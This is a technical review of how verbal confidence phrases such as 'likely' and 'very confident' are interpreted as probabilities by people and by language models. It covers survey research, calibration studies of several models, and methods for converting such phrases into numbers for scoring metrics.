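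Readers could arrive at such a difference by combining the phrase with what they already believe. Suppose a reader knows that a question is easy and, before seeing the reply, considers the probabilities 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 plausible in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3 to 4. Averaging these probabilities, each weighted by its plausibility times its degree of fit with "very confident" above, gives 0.93. For a hard question, with the ratio reversed, the same calculation gives 0.86, even though the phrase means the same thing in both cases.

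The seriousness of an outcome also affects how people interpret a phrase. Ulmer and colleagues cite Weber and Hilton's 1990 finding that people gave phrases higher probabilities when the outcome was more serious, even with the frequency of the events held constant. In a later experiment by Bonnefon and Villejoubert, "possible" suggested a higher probability when it described deafness than when it described insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. One explanation is that people soften bad news out of politeness, so a listener who hears that deafness is "possible" may suspect that the speaker thinks it is more likely than the word suggests. A reader who interprets a chatbot the same way could read "possibly" as a higher probability in a reply about a drug interaction than in one about a film's release date.

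Despite these effects, phrases still have meaning out of context. Mosteller and Youtz describe the effects of context in the studies they reviewed as mild. Wark tested some expressions both alone and inside sentences from intelligence reports, and the most common answers differed by no more than 10 points. However, Wark used only one sentence for each expression, and the most common answer can stay the same even when many individual answers change. Context effects are a stronger reason to distrust the number for one particular reply than to distrust averages over many subjects.

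The other phrases in a vocabulary also affect what each phrase can mean. Kent found that different groups of intelligence analysts used "probable" for quite different odds:

| Vocabulary | What "probable" meant on Kent's scale |
| --- | --- |
| Kent's own, with "almost certain" above "probable" | about 75% |
| Photo interpreters: "suspect", "possible", "probable" | "almost certain", about 93% |
| A research project: "possible", "probable", "highly probable", "firm" | a little better than even |

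For the photo interpreters, "probable" was the highest of three grades and covered everything up to near-certainty. The research project had two stronger grades, so its "probable" covered a lower part of the scale. The meaning of "very confident" would shift in the same way if one prompt offered it as the top choice and another offered "almost certain" above it. Kent's examples come from specialists' working habits, so they do not show how much the list of available phrases would change the number an ordinary reader assigns to one of them.

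### Phrases that point in opposite directions

Two phrases can imply the same probability and still steer a reader differently. "There is a small chance that the answer is Lyon" and "It is doubtful that the answer is Lyon" could both mean 15%, but a reader would expect a reason to consider Lyon after the first and a reason to look elsewhere after the second. As Budescu, Karelitz and Wallsten (2003) explain in *Predicting the directionality of probability words from their membership functions*, Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun proposed that most probability phrases are either positive or negative, separately from the numbers they imply. Positive phrases draw attention to the chance that something will happen, and negative phrases to the chance that it won't.

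Kent ran into this problem in practice. Under his table, a writer would call a 30% chance "improbable" or "unlikely". A reader ought to take a 30% chance of something important seriously, but Kent warned that these words would probably sound much more negative than the writer intended.

The intended message can even determine which outcome a word refers to. In *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013) studied which outcomes people associate with a phrase instead of asking them for a number. As the title suggests, if a battery usually lasts between 6 and 12 hours, people would tend to say that 12 hours is possible and that 6 hours is certain. "Possible" then describes an outcome that rarely happens, which is another reason not to read it as 40% or 50%.

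A phrase's direction matters when a researcher has to reverse the phrase, though it does not affect the Brier score, which uses only the number. In the human averages that *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* takes from Mosteller and Youtz, "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85% rather than 100%, so if "likely" is 70%, "unlikely" is 15%. "My answer is likely to be right" would then give a confidence of 70%, while "my answer is unlikely to be wrong" would give 85%, although the two sentences logically make the same claim.

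### Likelihood words and confidence words

Nearly all of this research concerns likelihood words, which describe how probable an event is. "Very confident" can describe that too, but it can also describe how good the speaker's evidence is. These are different, because someone can be very confident that a chance is 50%.

Suppose a person has tossed a coin 10,000 times and seen 5,000 heads. That person can be very confident that the chance of heads on the next toss is about 50%. For a bent coin that nobody has tossed, 50% might also be the best estimate, but the person would have little confidence in it. The estimate is the same in both cases, and only the quality of the evidence differs.

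Intelligence agencies report the probability of an event separately from their confidence in the judgment. In US National Intelligence Estimates, words such as "likely" and "unlikely" give the probability, while high, moderate or low confidence describes the information behind the judgment. High confidence generally means that the information is of high quality or that the question allows a solid judgment. An analyst can therefore have high confidence that an event is unlikely.

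For a factual question, the probability of interest is the chance that the model's answer is right. Good evidence usually raises this chance, but not always. Suppose historians who have examined all the records are evenly split between two towns as a composer's birthplace. A model that has learned this can be very confident in its account of the evidence, but whichever town it picks has a 50% chance of being right. Converting its "very confident" to 0.9 would overstate that chance by 40 percentage points.

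The ambiguity comes partly from the wording of the prompt. "How confident are you?" can be read either way, while "How likely is it that your answer is correct?" refers only to the probability. Yang and colleagues got better results from small models with the probability wording. This is consistent with the two expressions having different meanings, but their experiment did not test that explanation.

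There is also less research on phrases that contain words for confidence. Wesson and Pulford (2009), in *Verbal expressions of confidence and doubt*, had 96 British participants rate 30 such phrases on a 7-point scale. Participants rated 9 of the phrases as less confident in the past tense than in the present. The ratings put the phrases in order, but they are not probabilities. Counting the lowest point as 0 and the highest as 1 would turn a rating of 6 into 0.83, but the rating task gives no evidence that a speaker who uses the phrase is right 83% of the time. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, include these ratings in a table of 115 phrases, together with direct estimates of probability and the numerical ranges from Ruth Beyth-Marom's 1982 study. All the values are converted to a scale from 0 to 1, so a reader could easily take them for the same kind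 of measurement.

Combining the two kinds of words creates another problem. Kent considered "we believe it likely", in which each part means about 75% on his scale. Multiplying the two gives about 56%, which he called ridiculous. He thought that writers add "we believe" out of modesty and that readers should ignore it. Duan and colleagues instead average the values of all the phrases in a reply, citing evidence that listeners do this. If "I think" is 0.7 and "very likely" is 0.9, then "I think it is very likely" is 0.63 by multiplying, 0.9 by ignoring "I think", and 0.8 by averaging.

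Finally, adding a strong confidence word can weaken a statement. In nine experiments with 2,784 participants in total, people often judged statements marked as "certain" to be less reliable than the same statements without the word. Saying "I'm certain it's Lyon" instead of just "Lyon" raises the possibility of doubt. A table that puts "certain" at the top and treats an unhedged answer as neutral could therefore rank the two in the wrong order.

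### What averages can and cannot support

Despite this variation, averages over many people are fairly stable. Mosteller and Youtz compared 52 expressions across 20 studies, whose participants included students, physicians and science writers. The studies differed in their instructions and question formats, but the averages for most expressions varied only modestly. Mosteller and Youtz also reviewed evidence that meanings remained stable over 20 years and that translation had mild effects. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989) tested 18 expressions in three ways. Participants gave the best single number for a phrase, the range of numbers that suited it, and the phrases that suited a given number. The results were highly consistent across the three methods.

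Mosteller and Youtz found that adding "very" moves a phrase about halfway to the end of the scale, so if "likely" averages 70%, "very likely" should average about 85%. By the same rule, "very confident" would be 90% if "confident" were 80%, but the rule comes from words about likelihood and may not hold for words about confidence.

People can disagree widely about what number a phrase stands for even when the average of their answers is stable. If their numbers have a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, the average over 100 randomly chosen people has a standard error of only 1.3 points, but each person's number is still typically about 13 points from the average. Surveying more people would make the average more precise without reducing the disagreement.

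The averages can therefore support statements about groups. If many different people each call something "likely", it is reasonable to estimate that their average probability is around 70%. This is less reasonable for many replies from one language model, which are more like many remarks by one person than one remark by each of many people. If the model habitually writes "very likely" when its chance of being right is 70%, a table value of 85% is 15 points too high every time, and collecting more replies won't cancel the error.

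The averages can also be used to rank the phrases, as long as the phrases are far enough apart. Hardly anyone would put "unlikely" above "likely", and AUROC depends only on the ranking. The ranking is most reliable when the same speaker uses both phrases. Suppose one randomly chosen person says "likely" and another says "very likely". If the probabilities people mean by these phrases are normally distributed, with averages of 70% and 85% and a standard deviation of 13 points each, the first person would have the higher probability in mind about 21% of the time. The same problem can arise when comparing two models if one tends to say "likely" where the other says "very likely".

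The number that "very confident" conveys can change with the speaker's habits, the reader's expectations, the subject and the choice of other phrases. A table that gives only averages leaves out all of these, so it does not support a precise number for a single reply.

### Whether a published scale fixes the meaning

If ordinary usage does not settle what a phrase means, an organization can publish a definition. Kent tried this with a table of five grades, each with a central value and a margin, and a list of synonyms. He kept "possible" off the scale and wanted writers to use it only when they could not estimate the odds. Others objected to attaching fixed numbers to words, and he gave up on getting the agencies to adopt the table. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) later adopted its own scale for its reports.

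| Phrase | Kent's definition | Agreed range in Wark's survey | IPCC definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 80–100% | not on the scale |
| Highly likely (IPCC: very likely) | 87–99% | 75–95% | over 90% |
| Likely | 63–87% | 60–80% | over 66% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 10–30% | under 33% |
| Possible | no odds | no agreement | not on the scale |

The definitions are similar but not interchangeable. A 15% chance counts as "unlikely" for the IPCC and for most people in Wark's survey, but it is below Kent's range for the word. A 95% chance counts as "likely" under the IPCC's definition, which has no upper limit, but Kent would have called it "almost certain".

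Publishing a scale also does not ensure that readers follow it. The University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words* describes a survey of NATO officers who knew Kent's scale but did not use it in their answers. Participants in Kucharski's quiz disagreed most about "realistic possibility", which British intelligence officially defines as a 40% to 50% chance. Few of them are likely to have known the official definition, but most people who see the phrase in a news report don't know it either.

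Giving readers the definitions only partly solves this problem. In an experiment with sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, the numbers people assigned to the phrases differed from the official definitions even when they had the definitions available. Another experiment compared ways of presenting the standard for US intelligence reports. Without any guidelines, readers' interpretations matched the standard 32% of the time on average. Putting the range in brackets right after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", raised this to 66%. Neither a link to the full table nor a note shown on mouse hover improved the match substantially.

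Defining the phrases according to how readers already understand them can also help. Researchers who built scales this way found that people understood them better than the scales used by the IPCC and by US and British intelligence. This approach brings a phrase's official meaning closer to the average reader's interpretation, but it cannot match every reader's.

A prompt can define confidence phrases, for instance by telling a model to write "very confident" only when its chance of being right is between 90% and 95%. If the model follows the instruction, a researcher who knows the prompt can interpret the phrase as that range. Someone who sees only the reply still has to guess what "very confident" means, unless the model writes the range next to it.

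## Whether models use and read confidence phrases as people do

To test how a language model reads a confidence phrase, researchers ask it what number "likely" stands for when someone else calls a claim "likely", then compare its reply with the numbers people give. To test how the model uses the phrase, they collect the answers it called "likely" and count how many are right.

A model can interpret confidence phrases as people do without using them that way. Suppose it takes "likely" in a weather report to mean 70%, as people do on average, but is right on only 45 of the 100 answers it calls "likely". To interpret the word, the model only needs to know how people use it, which it can learn from text. To use the word in the same sense, it must also estimate its own chance of being right well and choose the phrase that fits the estimate.

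A confidence phrase could also mislead ordinary readers and still correspond to a reliable number. If a model's answers were right 60% of the time whenever it wrote "almost certain", on any kind of question, ordinary readers would overestimate its accuracy, but a developer who knew the figure could read the phrase as 60%.

### Reading another speaker's phrase

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, compared ten models with 94 people in the United States. Both groups were given sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and estimated the probability the speaker had in mind, from 0 to 100. The experiment covered 14 phrases and 60 statements. Nobody could check the statements, so participants had little opinion of their own to confuse with the speaker's.

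The main score is the share of human replies that match the model's reply. If 30% of human replies for "likely" were 70, a model that answered 70 would score 30%. A model that always gave the most common human reply would average 27.6%, the highest average possible. The table also shows the difference, in percentage points, between each model's average number for a phrase and the human average. The last two columns are for a second set of statements, which readers could recognize as true or false.

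| | Match, uncheckable | Distance, uncheckable | Match, checkable | Distance, checkable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual person, on average | 17.6% | 8.91 | 16.7% | 9.35 |
| Gemini | 25.4% | 4.09 | 21.3% | 7.23 |
| GPT-4 | 24.4% | 4.64 | 22.1% | 3.84 |
| Llama 3 70B | 23.6% | 5.56 | 18.9% | 13.73 |
| GPT-4o | 18.9% | 5.58 | 15.2% | 7.05 |
| OLMo 7B | 11.1% | 21.41 | 7.6% | 33.66 |

On the uncheckable statements, seven of the ten models matched the human replies significantly better than an individual person did. A model can do this without understanding the phrases better than people, because it scores higher by always giving the most common number. If 40% of people say 70, 30% say 75 and 30% say 80, a model that always says 70 scores 40%, while a randomly chosen person scores 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3², or 34%, on average. The models' replies did vary much less than people's, so a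 model's number for a phrase doesn't show how much people disagree about it.

### When the model's own belief changes the reading

Belem and colleagues made the checkable statements from easy trivia questions, using right answers for true statements and wrong answers for false ones. If Maria thinks it "possible" that Lima is the capital of Peru, her confidence doesn't depend on whether the reader knows that it is. But all ten models matched the human benchmark less well on these statements than on the uncheckable ones. The average drop was 4.3 percentage points for the models and 0.9 for people.

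The models' numbers were too high for true statements relative to false ones. In the six best models, the difference averaged 7.0 points, much more than in people. The difference varied by phrase, reaching 49.5 points for "possible" but about 6 for "uncertain" in most models. On another 400 statements, taken from school science questions, nine of the ten models showed a significant difference, and the averages ranged from 5.9 to 17.3 points.

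The same bias can affect what a model writes. In June 2024, Belem and colleagues gave ChatGPT two similar passages about scientists who believed that something was "probable". For the claim that human activity drives climate change, ChatGPT wrote a headline in which the scientists "conclude" it. For the claim that early vaccination raises the risk of autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link". The two headlines no longer convey the same confidence on the scientists' part, although a reader may well prefer the second to be cautious.

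This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a judge model to score confidence phrases. Suppose a model writes "It is possible that" before every answer, so the phrase carries no information. If the judge can identify every right answer and scores the phrase at 60% before right answers and 30% before wrong ones, the AUROC will be a perfect 1.0, but it will measure only the judge's knowledge. These models are old, and newer ones may be better at separating the speaker's belief from their own. A researcher can check a judge by attaching the same phrase to true and false statements and comparing its scores.

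### How newer models read single words

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* asked 19 models, ranging from Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability a word conveys by itself, without a speaker or a statement. Each model rated 11 words ten times, and the paper compared the results with the human averages from Mosteller and Youtz's review.

On average, the models put the words in the same order as people and gave nearly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but higher numbers for the other words. The models were about 5 points higher per word for "likely" and "unlikely", since their averages for the two words add up to about 96, while the human averages add up to 85. The difference per word was about 4 points for "probable" and "improbable", and about 1 point for "very likely" and "very unlikely".

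These differences are small compared with the typical disagreement between two people. The largest was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people put at 37% on average, although the human average is a poor benchmark for this word.

The abstract reports an upward bias for negative words such as "unlikely", but the evidence that the bias is larger for these words than for positive ones is weak. Their extra shift averaged 2.1 points (median 0.9) and was not significant when the models also had to explain their numbers. Part of the overall shift might come from changes in how people use the words, since the human studies are decades old.

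Asking for an explanation made most models' replies more uniform but did not remove the upward shift. It also caused strange errors. In one trial, gpt-oss-20b gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it estimated how likely the wording of the prompt was to occur in ordinary text.

The researchers warn that if a model writes "side effects are unlikely", a patient may infer a lower risk than the model intended. This would follow if models used a phrase for the same probabilities when writing as when reading, but a test of how they read phrases can't establish that.

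### From a number to a phrase and back

The same researchers tested whether each model converted numbers to phrases and phrases to numbers consistently. They gave the model a number, asked for a phrase that described it, and then asked in a separate request what number the phrase stood for. If a model turned 64 into "likely" and "likely" into 70, the error was 6 points.

Some error is unavoidable, because a model has fewer phrases than there are numbers. If its replies take *k* evenly spaced values, each value covers a stretch of the scale 100/*k* points wide. The average distance from the middle of a stretch is a quarter of its width, so the smallest possible average error is 25/*k*. A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of 25.

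| Model | Distinct values | Smallest possible error | Actual error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 4.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 6.63 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 1.79 | 7.05 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.79 | 15.02 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.50 | 26.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.12 | 27.01 |

Four of the 19 models did worse than 25, and Mistral-7B's results were indistinguishable from chance. Within a model family, larger models generally had smaller errors. So the best models can pick a phrase for a given number and recover roughly the same number from it. But the researcher supplies the number in this test, while a model expressing confidence in its own answer also has to come up with the number.

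### How often a model is right when it says "very likely"

Duan and colleagues measured how GPT-4o uses confidence phrases. They had it answer questions and express its confidence with phrases from a list, then fitted a number to each phrase so that the numbers predicted which answers were right. In their table, "very likely" has a value of 0.853 for people but only 0.355 for GPT-4o. They describe this as a difference in how people and models interpret the words, but they did not ask GPT-4o what any phrase meant. Their result is therefore compatible with the finding that models read phrases much as people do. GPT-4o could still read "very likely" as 85% when someone else says it.

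The table shows some of the values for the science questions of SciQ.

| Phrase | Fitted to GPT-4o's answers | Human value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolutely certain | 1.000 | 0.920 |
| Confident | 0.839 | 0.900 |
| I think | 0.710 | 0.630 |
| Almost certain | 0.677 | 0.920 |
| Very likely | 0.355 | 0.853 |
| Likely | 0.000 | 0.655 |

The fitted values are hard to accept as accuracies, because the last row would then mean that GPT-4o was never right when it wrote "likely". All of GPT-4o's published values are also multiples of 1/31, to three decimals. This would happen if someone rescaled two-decimal values spanning a range of 0.31 so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. Duan and colleagues rescale scores this way before calculating ECE, so they may have done it here too. If the original values ran from, say, 0.60 to 0.91, the published 0.355 for "very likely" would originally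 have been 0.71.

GPT-4o's phrases are in a different order from people's, with "I think" above "almost certain", and stretching would not change the order. This difference may not be reliable, because the table does not show how often GPT-4o used each phrase, and the fit moves the values of similarly worded phrases closer together. But there is other evidence of a mismatch. On the mathematics problems of GSM8K, human values for GPT-4o's phrases gave an AUROC of 0.41, so its wrong answers tended to have slightly stronger phrases than its right ones.

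### Whether a phrase keeps its accuracy on other questions

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, used a simpler measure. The value of a phrase is the share of answers containing it that are right:

$$\text{value}(w) = \frac{\text{right answers that contain } w}{\text{all answers that contain } w}$$

They calculated it separately for seven models on seven datasets covering general knowledge, mathematics, medicine and law. They then used the values as confidence scores for new questions, from either the same dataset or a different one, and calculated ECE. For comparison, they asked the models for numerical confidence.

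| Model | ECE, same dataset | ECE, different dataset | ECE, numerical confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.048 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| GPT-4o | 0.086 | 0.118 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.077 | 0.172 | 0.128 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.101 | 0.160 | 0.227 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.106 | 0.248 | 0.245 |
| Average of all seven models | 0.082 | 0.177 | 0.166 |

The figures in the first column are low partly because the value of each phrase was set using graded answers from the same dataset, while the numerical confidence was not corrected. When the values came from a different dataset, the error more than doubled on average, and the phrases were less well calibrated than the numerical confidence for six of the seven models.

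The order of the phrases also changed from one dataset to another. Liu and colleagues ranked each model's phrases by accuracy on every dataset and compared the rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.21, both when they included phrases with at least ten occurrences and when they required 100. Small samples therefore probably don't explain the low average, because the standard error for a phrase with a true accuracy of 70% falls from about 14 percentage points with ten answers to less than 5 with 100.

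GPT-4o reads confidence phrases much as people do but uses them inconsistently across datasets. In the experiment by Belem and colleagues, the average numbers it gave for other speakers' phrases differed from people's by less than 6 points. When it used phrases itself, the rank correlation between datasets was only 0.28, or 0.39 for phrases that occurred at least 100 times.

### How harder questions change a phrase's value

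A phrase can lose accuracy on harder questions even if the model's habits stay the same. Let *p* be the model's accuracy on a dataset, *a* the probability that it writes "likely" when its answer is right, and *b* the probability that it writes "likely" when its answer is wrong. The share of its "likely" answers that are right is then

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{"likely"}) = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

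Suppose a model says "likely" on 30% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. On an easy dataset where it gets 90% of questions right, the answers it marks "likely" are correct 93% of the time (0.27 / 0.29). On a hard dataset where it gets 50% right, they are correct 60% of the time (0.15 / 0.25). A mapping from phrases to probabilities fitted on the easy dataset would therefore be 33 points too high for "likely" on the hard one. For "likely" to mean the same probability on both, the model would have to detect that the questions were harder and use weaker phrases more often.

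Liu and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. The accuracy of a phrase rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy on the dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76. But difficulty alone would not change how the phrases rank, because at any given *p*, a phrase with a higher ratio of *a* to *b* always has higher accuracy. The low rank correlations therefore suggest that the ratios also change, and so that the models use the same phrases differently on different kinds of questions.

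This limits what a developer can do with a mapping fitted on one dataset. If the model's accuracy on the new questions is known, the odds form of the same formula can correct for difficulty:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{right} \mid w)}{\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid w)} = \frac{a}{b} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the example, the ratio of 1.5 gives odds of 13.5 to 1 on the easy dataset and 1.5 to 1 on the hard one, which are the 93% and 60% from before. The correction fails if the ratio has changed on the new dataset. The developer needs graded answers from that dataset to check this, and with enough of them could fit a new mapping instead.

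### Whether phrases track agreement among samples

Accuracy may be the wrong standard for judging confidence phrases. A model might use "I think" consistently for one level of internal confidence, even if that level is a poor guide to accuracy on some subjects. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility with 13 models and 11 datasets, using agreement among samples as the standard instead of accuracy.

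Liu and Cohan told each model to use at most one confidence phrase per sentence when it was uncertain. For each sentence in a reply, they generated more replies to the same question and had another model judge which ones contradicted the sentence. The sentence's score is the share that did not. If two of ten replies contradict one "I think" sentence and four of ten contradict another, the sentences score 0.8 and 0.6, and the value of "I think" is their average, 0.7. They call this value the marker internal confidence.

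They then measured how far each new sentence's score was from the value of the phrase it contained. The average distance ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 across models when the new sentences came from the same dataset, and from 0.12 to 0.29 when they came from a different one. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The increase is more informative than the distances themselves, because even a perfectly stable phrase would have some error on this test, as in the example, where 0.7 is off by 0.1 for both sentences.

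Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase of its own. When it is included, the order of the phrases looks much more stable than in the 2025 study, with rank correlations of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. The table shows how leaving it out changed the results for five models.

| Model | Rank correlation with unhedged sentences | Without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
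| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |

All but one of the correlations fell much closer to the earlier average of 0.21. Most of these models distinguish fairly consistently between hedging and not hedging, but much less consistently between different hedges. A reader can therefore learn more from whether a model hedged than from which hedge it used.

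The phrases' values were also close together. Their standard deviation divided by their average ranged from 0.08 to 0.29 across models. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest figure, which is what a standard deviation of 0.07 around an average of 0.9 would give, for example. Liu and Cohan note that the scores of individual sentences generally ran from 0 to 1, so the models had different levels of confidence to express. But most scores could still have been near 1, which would have left little variation for the phrases to reflect.

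Telling the models in the prompt that they had good insight into their own uncertainty made the problem worse. The values moved closer together in all four models tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the relative spread fell from 0.29 to 0.13.

These results are evidence against the idea that a model has its own stable meanings for confidence phrases, at least if agreement among samples is a good measure of internal confidence. A phrase could still track some other internal state more closely, such as the model's tendency to keep its answer when challenged.

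### Other models and other languages

A mapping fitted on one model is somewhat useful for another. Duan and colleagues fitted phrase values to one model's answers on SciQ and applied them to other models' answers on the same dataset. The AUROCs were between 0.60 and 0.72, so the order of the phrases must be partly the same across models. But AUROC depends only on how the values rank the answers, so the result doesn't show that answers marked "likely" are equally accurate in two models.

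More capable models may use confidence phrases more consistently. Across the seven models in the 2025 study, the correlation between a model's overall accuracy and the variability of its phrases' values was −0.88. Liu and Cohan found a weaker correlation, −0.44, in a larger and newer group of models. The phrases' values also tended to be closer together in their more accurate models, so greater stability did not make the phrases easier to tell apart.

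There is little solid evidence on languages other than English. Belem and colleagues mention a comparison by Tang and colleagues in which the numbers GPT-4 gave for phrases in Chinese prompts differed from those given by people in the United States. They caution that Chinese and English speakers may mean different things by "probable" or "very likely", so the difference may not be an error by the model. To find out, researchers would need to compare the model's numbers with those of Chinese speakers who read the same prompts.

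## Methods for turning confidence phrases into numbers

To calculate ECE or a Brier score from confidence phrases, a researcher has to give each phrase a number. Wang and Zhang list three common ways to get one: use people's ratings of the phrase, measure the model's accuracy on a small set of graded questions, or ask a judge model. A researcher can also define the phrases in advance, train a small model on human ratings, or replace the single number with a distribution.

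The choice of values can greatly change the result. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It calls 60 of its answers "very confident" and gets 45 of them right, and it calls the other 40 "somewhat confident" and gets 20 right. The table shows how the same 100 answers score with four different pairs of values for the two phrases.

| "Very confident" | "Somewhat confident" | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
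| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.241 | 0.632 |
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.215 | 0.632 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.213 | 0.632 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.228 | 0.5 |

With the values in the top row, the number assigned to "very confident" is 0.20 above its accuracy of 0.75, and the number assigned to "somewhat confident" is 0.10 above its accuracy of 0.50, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.16. The values in the third row equal the accuracies, so the ECE is zero. The model's answers and confidence phrases are the same in both cases, so a calibration score for phrases depends partly on the values assigned to them.

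AUROC depends only on how a table orders the two phrases. Pairing each of the 65 right answers with each of the 35 wrong ones gives 2,275 pairs. The right answer has the stronger phrase in 900 pairs and the same phrase in 1,075, and ties count as half. AUROC is therefore (900 + 537.5) / 2,275, or 0.632, for any values that put "very confident" above "somewhat confident". The result changes only if a table reverses the two phrases or gives them the same value, as in the last row.

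### What a reader infers and how often the model is right

Both 0.95 and 0.75 can be correct values for "very confident", because they can describe different things. If 0.95 is the probability of a right answer that readers infer from the phrase, the ECE of 0.16 measures how far the wording misleads them. The value of 0.75 is how often the model is right when it uses the phrase. A program that decides which answers to send to an expert needs that value.

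Confusing the two can hide a serious fault. If a developer set the values to 0.75 and 0.50 and then advertised an ECE of zero, the chatbot's users would still read "very confident" as 95%, which is 20 percentage points too high.

| Method | What the number estimates | What it takes to set it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey table | What an average reader infers from the phrase | Human ratings of phrases |
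| Defined classes | The range that a prompt or training assigns to the phrase | A definition, and graded answers if the model is trained |
| Measured accuracy | How often the model is right when it uses the phrase | Graded answers from that model |
| Judge model | What another model infers from the whole reply | A prompt for the judge |
| Trained mapper | What readers infer from the whole sentence | Human ratings of many sentences |
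| Distribution | The range of probabilities that the phrase can convey | Many ratings of each phrase |

### A table from human surveys

The simplest method is to look up each phrase in a table of survey averages. Tian and colleagues asked models to answer a question and choose an expression of confidence from a list that ran from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". They replaced each expression with its average value in a social media survey of 123 people. This assumes that the model's readers resemble those 123 people, and that a phrase means the same after an answer as it does on a questionnaire.

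Such a list is too short for models that choose their own words. Duan and colleagues pooled older sources into a table of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase.

Pooling could put phrases in the wrong order, because the values for two similar phrases may come from different participants or question formats. Suppose a pooled table gave "certain" a value of 0.96 but "absolutely certain" only 0.92. The difference of four percentage points would have little effect on ECE, but AUROC depends on the order. If a model got 48 of 50 "absolutely certain" answers right and 42 of 50 "certain" ones, AUROC would be 0.67 with the phrases in their natural order but 0.33 with the table's values, making a useful signal look worse than chance. Checking the order of similar phrases before using a pooled table would catch such reversals.

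The table of 115 phrases worked reasonably well. Duan and colleagues tested it on eight combinations of a model and a question set, and AUROC was clearly above 0.5 in all but one, GPT-4o on GSM8K. For GPT-4o on SciQ, the table did better than a method based on token probabilities by 4.7% and one based on repeated sampling by 5.6%.

### Classes with a definition

A researcher can decide what a phrase will mean and train the model to use it that way, instead of finding out what it already means. Lin and colleagues did this with GPT-3. They measured how often the model was right on each type of addition or subtraction question and divided the accuracy scale into five bands, each 20 percentage points wide. They assigned a word to each band and fine-tuned the model to write the word that matched its accuracy on that type of question. To score the replies, they converted each word to the midpoint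 of its band (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%).

"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" compares the confidence labels "lowest", "low", "medium", "high" and "highest" with the names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom", and uses the names because they worked very slightly better. The difference is too small to suggest that the words' ordinary meanings do harm, but the result does show that the model didn't need them. After a few thousand examples, "sam" could stand for a level of confidence as well as "low" could. However, a reader without the key can't tell what level "sam" expresses.

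Converting a word to the midpoint of its band loses some precision. If the true probabilities are spread evenly over the band, the midpoint is off by 5 percentage points on average and by 10 at most, which adds about 0.003 to the Brier score. But GPT-3 got nearly every question wrong on many of the training types, so probabilities in the bottom band were probably much closer to 0% than to 10%. Converting each word to the average accuracy of the training questions in its band would have been more accurate.

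The larger risk is that the model won't apply the definition correctly to new questions. The table compares the five words with a version of the model that Lin and colleagues trained to write percentages. It also includes a baseline that gave every answer the same confidence, chosen to fit the training questions. One test set contained multiplication, division and related problems, and the other contained questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. Lin and colleagues calculated ECE using bins that each held the same number of answers.

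| | Brier score, several answers | ECE, several answers | Brier score, multiplication and division | ECE, multiplication and division |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Percentages | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Five words | 0.290 | 0.240 | 0.127 | 0.106 |
| Same value for every answer | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

The words did worse than percentages on one test set and better on the other, so five levels weren't obviously too few. Both versions were underconfident on the questions with several answers. GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on those question types but only 21% on the types in the training data, and the model hadn't learned to raise its stated confidence enough.

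If token probabilities are available, a researcher can get values between the midpoints by weighting each word's midpoint by its probability. When a model gives "high" and "medium" a probability of one half each, the weighted average is 60%. For the five words, weighting lowered the ECE on questions with several answers from 0.240 to 0.217, but raised it on multiplication and division from 0.106 to 0.133.

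A developer who can't train the model can put the definition in the prompt. The researcher then knows which number to assign to the phrase, but the model may not follow the definition. Models often ignore similar instructions about numbers. For example, they kept writing values near 100 on a scale where 60 meant no confidence. Researchers therefore have to grade the answers that contain "very confident" to find out whether the phrase covers the intended range.

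### The measured accuracy of each phrase

Researchers can also grade the model's answers and assign each phrase the percentage of answers using it that were correct, as Liu and colleagues did. This assumes that answers with the same phrase will be correct about as often on new questions, but Liu and colleagues' results contradict this when the questions come from a different dataset.

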